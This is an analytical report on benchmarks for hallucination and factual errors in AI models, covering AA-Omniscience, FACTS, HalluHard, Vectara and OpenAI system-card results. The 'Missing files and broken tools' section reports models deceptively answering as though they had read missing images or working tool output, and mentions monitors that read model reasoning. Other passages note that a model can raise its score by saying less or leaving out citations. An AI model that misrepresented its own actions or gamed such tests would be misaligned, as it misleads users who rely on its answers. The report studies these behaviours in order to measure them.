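On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

Carbon's figures imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on 5%. It got fewer right than Fable 5.1 but made less than a quarter as many errors. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it was right on at most about 48% of the questions. A model can achieve a very low hallucination rate by often declining to answer, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

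These results are from version 1.1, which replaced the original in October 2026. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, so most models now score lower even though they have not changed. Suppose it removed 10 of every 100 questions, and GPT-5.5 had answered all 10 correctly. The model would then be right on 47 of the remaining 90, or 52%, and wrong on 41%. Its net score would fall from 20 to 11. Its hallucination rate would stay at 86%, because right answers are not used to calculate it.

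Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, so Carbon's 54 and GPT-5.5's 20 cannot be used to measure the gap between the two models. However, the best score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 54 a year later, and this probably reflects real progress because the change of version lowered most scores.

Grading changes can also affect scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the grading of several tests, including AA-Omniscience, and the index scores rose slightly. Benchmark developers may have to make such revisions often. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests researchers had expected to remain difficult for years become saturated within months.

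### Leaked questions

A model's benchmark score overstates what it knows if the benchmark's questions and answers are in its training data. SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, so developers may accidentally include them when they collect web pages for training. Artificial Analysis published only 10% of its original questions and keeps the rest private. If the public questions had leaked into training data, models should score higher on them than on the private ones.

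Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models when it launched version 1.1. The models' public and private net scores had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. A leak that raised every model's public score equally would leave the correlation high, so the average difference is more informative. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions, which gives no sign of a widespread leak.

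An average can miss a leak that affects one model. If the public set still has about 600 questions, the net score of a model like GPT-5.5 has a standard error of about 4 points from chance alone, so a small advantage from leaked questions would be hard to detect. Jackson and colleagues chose the original public questions so that models' results on them would match those on the full set, which makes close agreement less surprising for older models. A later leak could still have raised the scores of newer ones.

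Even without using leaked questions, developers can target the kind of fact that benchmarks cover. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how the model's developers compared answers with and without search to find gaps in its training text, then treated factual web pages as a separate part of that text. The paper presents this as a way to improve factual knowledge, and it may well do so, but the gain could be larger on short benchmark questions than on users' questions.

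### Closed-book scores and products that search

Many products can look up facts that the model never learned. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports tests in which a smaller model with search did much better on short factual questions than a larger one without it. Providing the right passage also narrows the gap between models. In *NanoKnow* (2026), adding passages multiplied accuracy on one set of questions by 4.4 for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest, partly because the smallest started with a lower score. All the models tested in *NanoKnow* were tiny by commercial standards.

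A model's accuracy without search, or closed-book score, is a poor guide to how much it will gain from search. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), the models checked claims with similar accuracy without search, but search raised accuracy by 27 points for Qwen3-8B and 42 for gpt-oss-120b. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that are hard to answer by browsing. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score but gained 28.5 points from search, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4 points from a closed-book score of 20.4. These closed-book scores also show that a high score on a search benchmark can come partly from memory.

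A model that can search still needs knowledge from training to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that takes it to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. A model that recognizes the limits of its knowledge may also be better at deciding when to search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low accuracy but low hallucination rates may suit systems that pass difficult questions to a search tool.

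The closed-book error rate matters more when the product searches less often. Suppose a model is wrong on 37% of difficult questions without search and 5% with it. If it searches for 90% of them, it is wrong on 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 37% = 8.2%. If it searches for only half, it is wrong on 21%. Ferrazzi and colleagues found a search rate close to half when their agent checked claims against Wikipedia.

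Search may make little difference on questions that models already answer well. *WildSEEK* (2026) tested models on information-seeking questions, including some that called for analysis. Turning on search changed the factuality scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of questions that models often get wrong, so search probably helps more on these benchmarks than on ordinary questions.

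Closed-book tests also leave out many of the facts people most need to search for. SimpleQA and the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) include only facts that stay the same or that the question ties to a date. Tests that require a single answer exclude facts on which reliable sources differ. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) instead tests whether a model can recall every verified account, and gives only partial credit for recalling one of several.

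Even with search, a model can give an outdated answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, open models gave outdated answers to 53 of 262 sports questions (20%) when they relied only on the short extracts in the search results. When they cited a page they had opened, 1 of 48 answers was outdated. A closed-book benchmark cannot detect this difference because it doesn't test search or how the model uses the results.

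## Benchmarks for summaries, long answers and conversations

Researchers can grade short factual answers against a key, but a summary or a page of advice has no single right wording. They therefore check whether each statement is supported, either by a document they supplied or by sources on the web. Judge models do nearly all of this grading, so the scores also depend on how often the judges are wrong.

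### Answers from a supplied document

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark of 1,719 prompts. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. One request is for a summary of a French study on pregnancy after age 40. The prompt writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so the benchmark leaves out some of the hardest work professionals give models.

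A judge model passes an answer only if every claim that needs support has it. A page of sound medical advice would fail if it included one invented remark about taking a drug with food. The score is the share of answers that pass, averaged over several judges. The first version used judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

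The judge's instructions also made a large difference. Jacovi and colleagues tested several versions on about 400 answers that people had labelled. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on the whole answer, it passed 94% of the ungrounded answers. When it had to label each sentence, it passed 32% of them, but it also failed 17% of the grounded answers, up from 1%.

Google updated the judges in December 2025 and kept the prompts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports how the new judges did on 320 labelled answers. The published percentages imply these counts:

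| Judge | Grounded answers wrongly failed | Ungrounded answers wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 of 252 (17%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |
| GPT-5 | 69 of 252 (27%) | 22 of 68 (32%) |

The judges agreed with people on 76% and 72% of the answers. A program that passed every answer would have caught no errors but still agreed with people on 79%.

If these error rates applied to every model, a model would score about 78% if all its answers were grounded and about 42% if none were. OpenAI's o3 scored 36%, which is below that minimum, so either the judges' error rates vary between models or many of o3's answers were disqualified for failing to address the request. In either case, a score of 74% does not mean that 26% of a model's answers contain an unsupported claim.

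### The FACTS suite

The new version of FACTS Grounding is one of four tests in a suite that Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced. The Parametric test asks closed-book questions, the Search test gives models a web search tool, and the Multimodal test asks about images. The overall FACTS score is the average of the four. These are some of the scores from December 2025:

| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | Overall |
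|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |

The average score can hide a decline on one test. Google DeepMind points out that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Search test and 35% fewer on the Parametric test. But the newer model failed about a fifth more often on the Grounding test. An operator whose assistant answers from a curated collection should look at the Grounding score before the overall score.

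Claude's scores of 31% in the Parametric column and 73% in the Search column don't show how much search improved its accuracy, because the two tests use different questions. The Parametric questions are about single facts that appear in Wikipedia and that five open models all got wrong. Many of the Search questions need several steps, and the researchers removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

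The paper compares results with and without search on the same questions for only one group, Wiki Two-Hop, which makes up about half of the Search test. One of these questions asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted orphan status to a drug identified by its database number. Gemini models available when the researchers wrote the questions got 30% right without search and 38% with it. The gain is small, but the models were older and the researchers had not yet finished filtering the questions.

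Every model in the Search test uses the same engine, Brave, so no model benefits from its developer's own search technology. Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly and averaged 3.4 searches per question, fewer than most of its rivals. It was wrong on about 12% of questions and declined 4%. Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong on fewer questions, 10%, but scored lower because it declined 17%.

For the Multimodal test, people wrote a list of facts for each image and marked the essential ones. An answer passes if it covers most of the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the list, in the image or in common knowledge. One model's description of a mural by the artist Kay Rosen included all four essential facts but failed because it described her black signature as white and gave the wrong location for it.

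### Vectara's summary leaderboard

Vectara, which sells RAG and hallucination-detection software, has ranked models since 2023 by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. The original test used short documents, according to Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. By late 2025, the leading models' scores were too similar for the test to distinguish them well.

Vectara therefore replaced its 1,000 documents with more than 7,700. The new documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and include material from law, medicine and finance. About half are relatively simple, like a news article on panic attacks, and half are complex, like a technical manual on how a processor starts up. Vectara keeps the documents private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

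The model has to summarize each document in no more than 20% of its length, without drawing inferences or using outside knowledge. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. This rate excludes documents that the model declined to summarize, so Vectara also publishes the share that each model did summarize.

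Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which led the FACTS suite, was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%. One possible reason is that stronger reasoning models draw more inferences, and the instructions forbid even sound ones.

Vectara calls the new rates "much higher than before", but its announcement gives no earlier rates for the same models, so it does not show how much any model's rate rose. Even a direct comparison would not isolate the effect of the documents, because Vectara also changed the instructions. Within the new test, though, rates rose with document length and complexity.

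The choice of judge also affects these rates. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a second judge that Vectara's researchers built because they had found weaknesses in existing detectors. It prompts a language model with examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. These are not comparable with the main leaderboard's rates, because FaithJudge also covers question answering and descriptions of structured data.

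### Long answers without a supplied document

When no document comes with the question, the grader has to find its own evidence. LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, uses a grader called Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). SAFE splits an answer into claims. For each claim, a model writes a Google query, reads the short extracts in the results, and may adjust its next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

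OpenAI has published results on LongFact and on FActScore, an older test that asks for biographies. Its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* covers seven OpenAI models up to the GPT-5 family. Without search, their hallucination rates ranged from 0.8% to 9.6% on the two parts of LongFact and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, all five models tested had rates between 0.6% and 5.7% on every part.

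Fan and colleagues argue that such low rates reflect easy topics, because most LongFact questions are about subjects that the web covers extensively. They also found that SAFE is less reliable on technical claims, since the extracts it uses may omit the relevant sentence. In one case, a model cited a physics review for the claim that hypothetical particles called leptoquarks could contribute to a rare decay. The review supports this claim, but SAFE rejected it because no extract contained the passage.

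### HalluHard

In February 2026, Fan and colleagues released HalluHard to test harder subjects over a whole conversation. It has 950 opening questions:

| Subject | Questions | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 250 | 200 from a study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, 50 modelled on past bar examinations |
| Research | 250 | Abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them little cited and half very well known |
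| Medicine | 250 | Clinical guidelines published before 2023 |
| Coding | 200 | Requests for programs in Python, R, Scala and Elixir |

After the tested model answers, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation. It does this twice, which gives three turns. The tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim. The follow-up questions depend on its earlier answers, so two models do not take exactly the same test.

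The judge extracts claims and their citations. For each claim, it searches up to five times and, unlike SAFE, can open the web pages and PDF files it finds. It then selects the most relevant text, up to about 1,500 words, and looks for reference failures and content failures, either of which counts as a hallucination. To save money, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each subject except coding and checked five claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model.

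Code rarely comes with citations, so for coding answers the judge looks for packages and functions that do not exist. For example, a model might call "read_jsonl" from pandas, a widely used Python library that has no such function. An answer fails if it contains even one invented item. The coding rates are therefore calculated per answer and the others per claim, and the published averages mix the two.

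| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. It did not help GPT-5.2 in law or Claude in coding, where the rates rose by 2.1 and 3.3 points. With samples of this size, those increases could easily be due to chance, so they suggest that search had no clear benefit there but don't show that it did harm. In law, changing how long GPT-5.2 reasoned had a larger effect than search, but with no consistent pattern. Its rate was 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

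The 84% rate includes true claims with wrong citations, so it is not the share of Claude's claims about research that were false. The judge is very strict about citations, and rejected one because the model gave an article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. Without search, a model has to recall such details from training.

The results for research questions show how much of the problem was due to bad references:

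| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Content failures where the reference was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 74% |
| with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 24% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 64% |
| with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 48% |

The last column estimates the share of correctly cited sources that did not support the claim. Under its published instructions, the judge must fail a claim's content whenever the reference fails, so the content column includes nearly all the reference failures, and the estimate removes them. Search cut this share by two-thirds for Claude but only by a quarter for GPT-5.2.

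Fan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the sources the two models chose. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDF files that it could not open. GPT-5.2's sources may still have been more authoritative.

Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, partly because models repeated their earlier mistakes. Rates fell in coding, where conversations tended to move from a broad request to a narrow one, such as fixing a single function. Models also hallucinated less in popular programming languages. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 29% of its Python answers and 62% of its Elixir answers.

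The tested models all date from August to December 2025, so the rates probably overstate how often the best current models fail. Without reasoning or search, the rate fell from 71.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, released four months later.

### How often the judge is right

To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked the claims in 10 answers to research questions. This took about ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first. The table shows how often each judge agreed with them:

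| Comparison | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge seems nearly as reliable on content as a second person, but the comparison is tilted in its favor. Fan and colleagues compared the judges with the students' consensus. The percentages fit a set of 107 claims, where the students agreed on the content of 99 and the judge matched them on 87 of those. If so, the comparison excluded the claims that divided the students, which were probably the hardest. The judge's lead over SAFE would also be only six claims.

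In a second test, on law, a human annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. The annotator could see each decision before judging it, which tends to increase agreement.

The judge made mistakes in both directions. It rejected a real appeals court decision because it could not confirm the page numbers. It also accepted a claim that a trademark case set a general rule about puns, when the court had decided only that the name "Fish-Fri" was descriptive. Some disagreements came from differing standards, since even the students did not always agree on how closely a source had to match a claim's wording.

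Such errors change the measured rates even if they are equally common in both directions. If the judge wrongly decides 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones, then

measured rate = 0.12 + 0.76 × true rate.

Claude's 29.6% on research questions with search would then mean a true rate of about 23%, and its 84.0% without search would mean about 95%. Search would still have helped, and by more than the published figures suggest. However, 10 answers are too few to show whether the judge errs equally often in each direction, or whether its errors affect all models equally. The judge, GPT-5-mini, is an OpenAI model, so it could favour answers from OpenAI models.

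### Scoring well by saying less

A model can improve its score on many of these tests by making fewer claims. Suppose four models answer a pharmacist who asks what to know before giving a drug to a patient with severe kidney disease. One answer is vague and says only that the dose limit is lower. Another is short and gives the dose, the time of day and the reason for the limit. The other two add more advice, some of it unsupported.

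One way to reward useful detail is F1@K, a measure that LongFact's developers introduced. If an answer makes *N* claims and *S* of them are supported, then

precision = *S*/*N* and recall = min(*S*/*K*, 1).

*K* is the number of supported facts that the researchers think a good answer should contain. F1@K combines precision and recall with the same formula as F1.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Every claim supported? | F1@K, *K* = 3 | F1@K, *K* = 8 |
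|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1 | 1 | 100% | yes | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 100% | yes | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Full | 10 | 8 | 80% | no | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Padded | 20 | 14 | 70% | no | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The vague answer ties for first on precision alone. F1@K ranks it last, but the order of the other answers depends on *K*. The short answer ranks first at *K* = 3, but at *K* = 8 it ranks below even the padded answer, which contains six unsupported claims. That is the wrong order for a question about a dangerous drug. F1@K also treats all facts as equally important, so an answer can score well without giving the dose.

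A list of essential facts avoids this problem, although people have to write one for every question. On the Multimodal test, GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59%, so GPT-5 would rank higher on that measure alone. But Gemini covered the essential facts in 68% of its answers, compared with 60% for GPT-5. When an answer had to do both, Gemini scored 46.9% and GPT-5 44.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

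FACTS Grounding instead disqualifies answers that do not properly address the request. Asked why a company's revenue fell, a model might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this reply, but the reply does not explain the fall. In the first version, disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost first place as a result. The benchmark probably missed many evasive answers, because all three judges had to agree to disqualify an answer, and GPT-4o seems to have caught only about a fifth of those that people had marked.

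HalluHard checks up to five claims from each answer, however long it is. Fan and colleagues argue that this makes models comparable and prevents brevity from inflating their scores. The cap does stop long answers from dominating the total, but brevity can still improve a score. In the example above, the judge would find no errors in the short answer and, on average, one among five claims from the full answer. A model could also improve its score by leaving citations off low-confidence claims, because the judge extracts only claims with citations.

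Huang recommends separately measuring faithfulness, correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered. HalluHard's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in law show why a single rate is not enough. When the researchers raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, its hallucination rate barely changed, from 46.2% to 44.8%. But the number of checkable claims rose from 1,184 to 1,454, even with the limit of five per answer. The sample therefore contained about 166 more supported claims and 104 more hallucinated ones.

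## Error rates in everyday use

Researchers choose most benchmark questions because they are difficult for models, so a high error rate on a benchmark does not mean that users get wrong answers as often. Measuring the error rate in everyday use requires grading answers to questions that users actually ask. Developers can take these questions from their own users' conversations, but outsiders usually have to put together their own set.

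### OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could search the web, as could the judge model that extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. The table compares the results with the same models' error rates on SimpleQA without search.

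| Model | Wrong claims, ChatGPT prompts | Answers with a major error, ChatGPT prompts | Wrong answers, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 52% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 47% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 40% |

SimpleQA ranked the best model first but gave little idea of how much better it was. Compared with o3, the reasoning model it replaced, gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts but gave only 13% fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA. On the long-answer tests LongFact and FActScore, it made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. This was true with and without search, so search alone does not explain why the gap between the two models varies across the three tests.

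The faster model that answered most ChatGPT questions, gpt-5-main, made fewer wrong claims per answer than GPT-4o partly because it made fewer claims overall. OpenAI reports 5.9 correct claims per answer for gpt-5-main and 6.8 for GPT-4o. If every claim was either right or wrong, gpt-5-main made about 6.5 claims per answer, of which 0.6 were wrong, and GPT-4o made about 7.8, of which 1.0 was wrong. Wrong claims per answer therefore fell by 38%, but the share of claims that were wrong fell by only 26%.

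The judge model is hard to assess. People who independently checked claims it had graded agreed with it 75% of the time, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. But the judge marked no more than 13% of any model's claims as wrong. If people marked fewer, the two could have disagreed on at most 26% of ordinary claims, and only if they never marked the same one. The 25% disagreement in the checked sample is close to that maximum, so the sample probably contained unusually many doubtful claims. If so, the 75% figure does not show how many errors the judge misses in ordinary answers.

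OpenAI used the same method for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and found the Thinking version about as accurate as its predecessors, or slightly better. With search, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays and current events. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), also gives rates per answer:

| Answers with an error | With search | Without search |
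|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 6.1% | 12.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement was in answers written with search. GPT-5.2's 6.1% is not directly comparable to gpt-5-thinking's 4.8%, because the 4.8% counts only major errors and the GPT-5.2 announcement does not separate major errors from minor ones. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.2 at its maximum reasoning effort, which most ChatGPT users don't use.

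### Harder prompts in 2026

More recent system cards report different measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results for the August 2026 versions of the GPT-5.6 models on three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A judge model with web access graded the answers. OpenAI does not state whether the tested models could also search the web.

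GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger model, had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant, its predecessor in ChatGPT, on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate was over 60% lower on the high-stakes questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI warns that these rates do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use, because it chose prompts on which models were likely to fail.

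OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures factual errors by GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, using only conversations in which users had flagged an error. It checks whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at low reasoning settings.

Testing on flagged conversations can exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each make an error in 10% of answers, independently of each other. If users flag 50 of the old model's errors, the new model will fail on about 5 of those 50 conversations and seem to make 90% fewer errors, although the two are equally reliable. The exaggeration is smaller in practice because some questions are hard for every model, and because OpenAI compares Astra with Sol, which may not have written the flagged answers. GPT-5.6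 Sol's gain was about as large on the high-stakes questions, which OpenAI did not describe as flagged by users, so the use of flagged conversations is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Flagged conversations also contain only errors that users noticed. A pharmacist who accepts the outdated limit of 100 mg has no reason to report it. An invented restaurant is easier to catch, because a customer who goes there finds that it doesn't exist. A model could therefore improve on this test while making as many unnoticed errors as before.

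### Missing files and broken tools

If the pharmacist attaches the current drug label but the upload fails, the model should point out that there is no file. If it answers as though it had read the label, the pharmacist has a false reason to trust the dose. OpenAI classes this as deception, meaning that the answer misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned, even if the dose is right.

OpenAI tests for it by removing the images from questions about scientific charts, by making the browsing tool return errors, and by setting coding tasks that are impossible to complete. The table gives the share of deceptive responses from the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 system cards:

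| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool fails | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Image is missing | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% |
| Image is missing, strict answer format | – | – | 34% | 89% |
| Coding task is impossible | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks with disabled tools and missing inputs, and rewarded it for saying that it could not complete them. The gains were large, but those on missing images did not last. OpenAI attributes part of the decline to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed instead of reporting that there was no image. Strict formats cannot be the whole reason, since the model still invented an answer 54% of the time when the format was looser. The two system cards may also have used somewhat different versions of the test, so the jump from 9% to 34%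 is less certain than the rise between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Operators can prevent some of these errors. If their software accepts only a number, the model has no way to report a missing file, so the output format should include a value for "no image received".

The rise in the coding test is less worrying than it looks. In some tasks, the request did not match the code GPT-5.2 had been given, and the model tried to build the whole program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model did the work and did not falsely claim to have finished.

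In real conversations, deception fell over the same period. Before release, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 to some ChatGPT users and had automated monitors read the model's reasoning. The monitors found deception 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. They looked for false reports of tool results, fabricated facts and citations, and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them, among other things. They probably miss false claims that the model's reasoning also treats as fact, so 1.6% is not a hallucination rate. The same model did much better than its predecessor in everyday use but much worse on missing images. Either result alone could mislead an operator, depending on how often its users send images.

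GPT-6 Astra's card describes a simpler test, in which a task needs a search but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the standing instructions that discourage such behaviour in its own products. Companies that build on the models through OpenAI's developer service may need to write similar instructions.

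### News questions

The largest outside study of everyday error rates is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. Journalists graded over 3,000 answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

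The EBU and BBC found a significant issue, which they define as one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. They count problems with sources, missing context and unmarked opinion as well as factual errors. Sources were the most common problem, with 31% of answers giving no source, the wrong one or a misleading one. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of answers, a measure closer to what OpenAI counts. More than half of the answers with a significant issue therefore had no major accuracy problem.

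Results also depend on how serious a problem must be to count. Including minor problems raises the share of responses with a problem from 45% to 81%, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant issues in 76% of its answers and significant sourcing issues in 72%. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing issues in less than 25% of every other assistant's answers. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35% for any significant issue and 17% for sourcing, so the overall figure of 45% is a poor estimate for any of the four.

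The broadcasters' 20% rate of major accuracy problems is close to OpenAI's figures of 20.6% for GPT-4o and 22.0% for o3. This may be a coincidence, since the broadcasters tested four companies' products and asked only about news, where facts change quickly. But it shows that their results need not contradict OpenAI's. Much of the gap between the broadcasters' 45% and OpenAI's 4.8% comes from counting sourcing problems and from comparing a mix of assistants with OpenAI's best model of the time.

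The broadcasters are independent of the AI companies, but they have interests of their own. Assistants reuse their journalism and sometimes attribute false claims to them, and the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to act. A stricter definition of a sourcing problem would strengthen their case. But journalists are also well placed to recognize an answer that distorts their own reporting. The study found some improvement since a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025. Both studies describe assistants of 2025, so neither gives current error rates.

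### Why tests of the same model disagree

GPT-5.2 Thinking shows how far results for one model can spread. All of these tests used model graders:

| Test | Search | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompts about law | on | wrong claims | under 1% |
| ChatGPT prompts | on | answers with an error | 6.1% |
| ChatGPT prompts | off | answers with an error | 12.0% |
| HalluHard, law | on | claims with a failed reference or unsupported content | 35.6% |
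| Research reports audited by Onweller and colleagues | on | citations whose page does not support the facts | 41.2% |

The two results on law are the most striking because one error rate is more than 35 times the other, even though both count individual claims and the model could search in both tests. Differences in the questions explain some of the gap. A ChatGPT user may ask how much notice a landlord has to give, while most of HalluHard's legal questions come from a study of professional research tools. HalluHard also counts a true claim as an error if its citation is faulty, whereas OpenAI's grader looks for factual errors and would probably pass the claim. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to grade the same answers under both sets of rules, which would take little effort because the answers already exist.

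Search cut GPT-5.2's error rate per answer on ChatGPT prompts from 12.0% to 6.1%. It made a much larger difference on the difficult questions in SimpleQA, where GPT-5-thinking got about 95% right with search and 55% without it. A score measured without search therefore overstates the error rate of a product that searches, especially on difficult questions.

Error rates can differ by a factor of six or more depending only on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. If GPT-5.2 made 7.5 claims per answer, about as many as gpt-5-thinking, and its errors were independent, then errors in 6.1% of answers would correspond to errors in 0.8% of claims.

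The treatment of refusals can even reverse a ranking. These are the SimpleQA results for two models in OpenAI's GPT-5 card, with the error rate calculated in three ways:

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |

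The smaller model is more reliable by the first and third calculations and less reliable by the second. The third resembles the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience. The second is the most informative for someone who reads only the answers a model gives, while the first is more useful to an operator who worries about the total number of false statements.

Benchmarks can still help predict everyday errors, and they predict better when they resemble the actual use. A law firm would learn more from HalluHard than from a test on average ChatGPT prompts, and a company that answers questions about parcel deliveries would learn little from either.

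### What a good field measurement would need

A good measurement would start with a random sample of real questions. OpenAI already has a method for drawing one, described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Researchers took past ChatGPT conversations at random, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used a program to label the results. They estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. To check the method, they had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own past replies and compared the estimates with its real rates. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

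The researchers used this sample to estimate how much prohibited content there was, but the card's section on hallucinations covers conversations that users flagged. Factual errors are probably harder to label, since a program can recognize harassment from the text alone but has to look up a date or a dose to check it. The sample also leaves out users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data and all conversations with images, so the researchers could not use it to detect invented descriptions of missing images.

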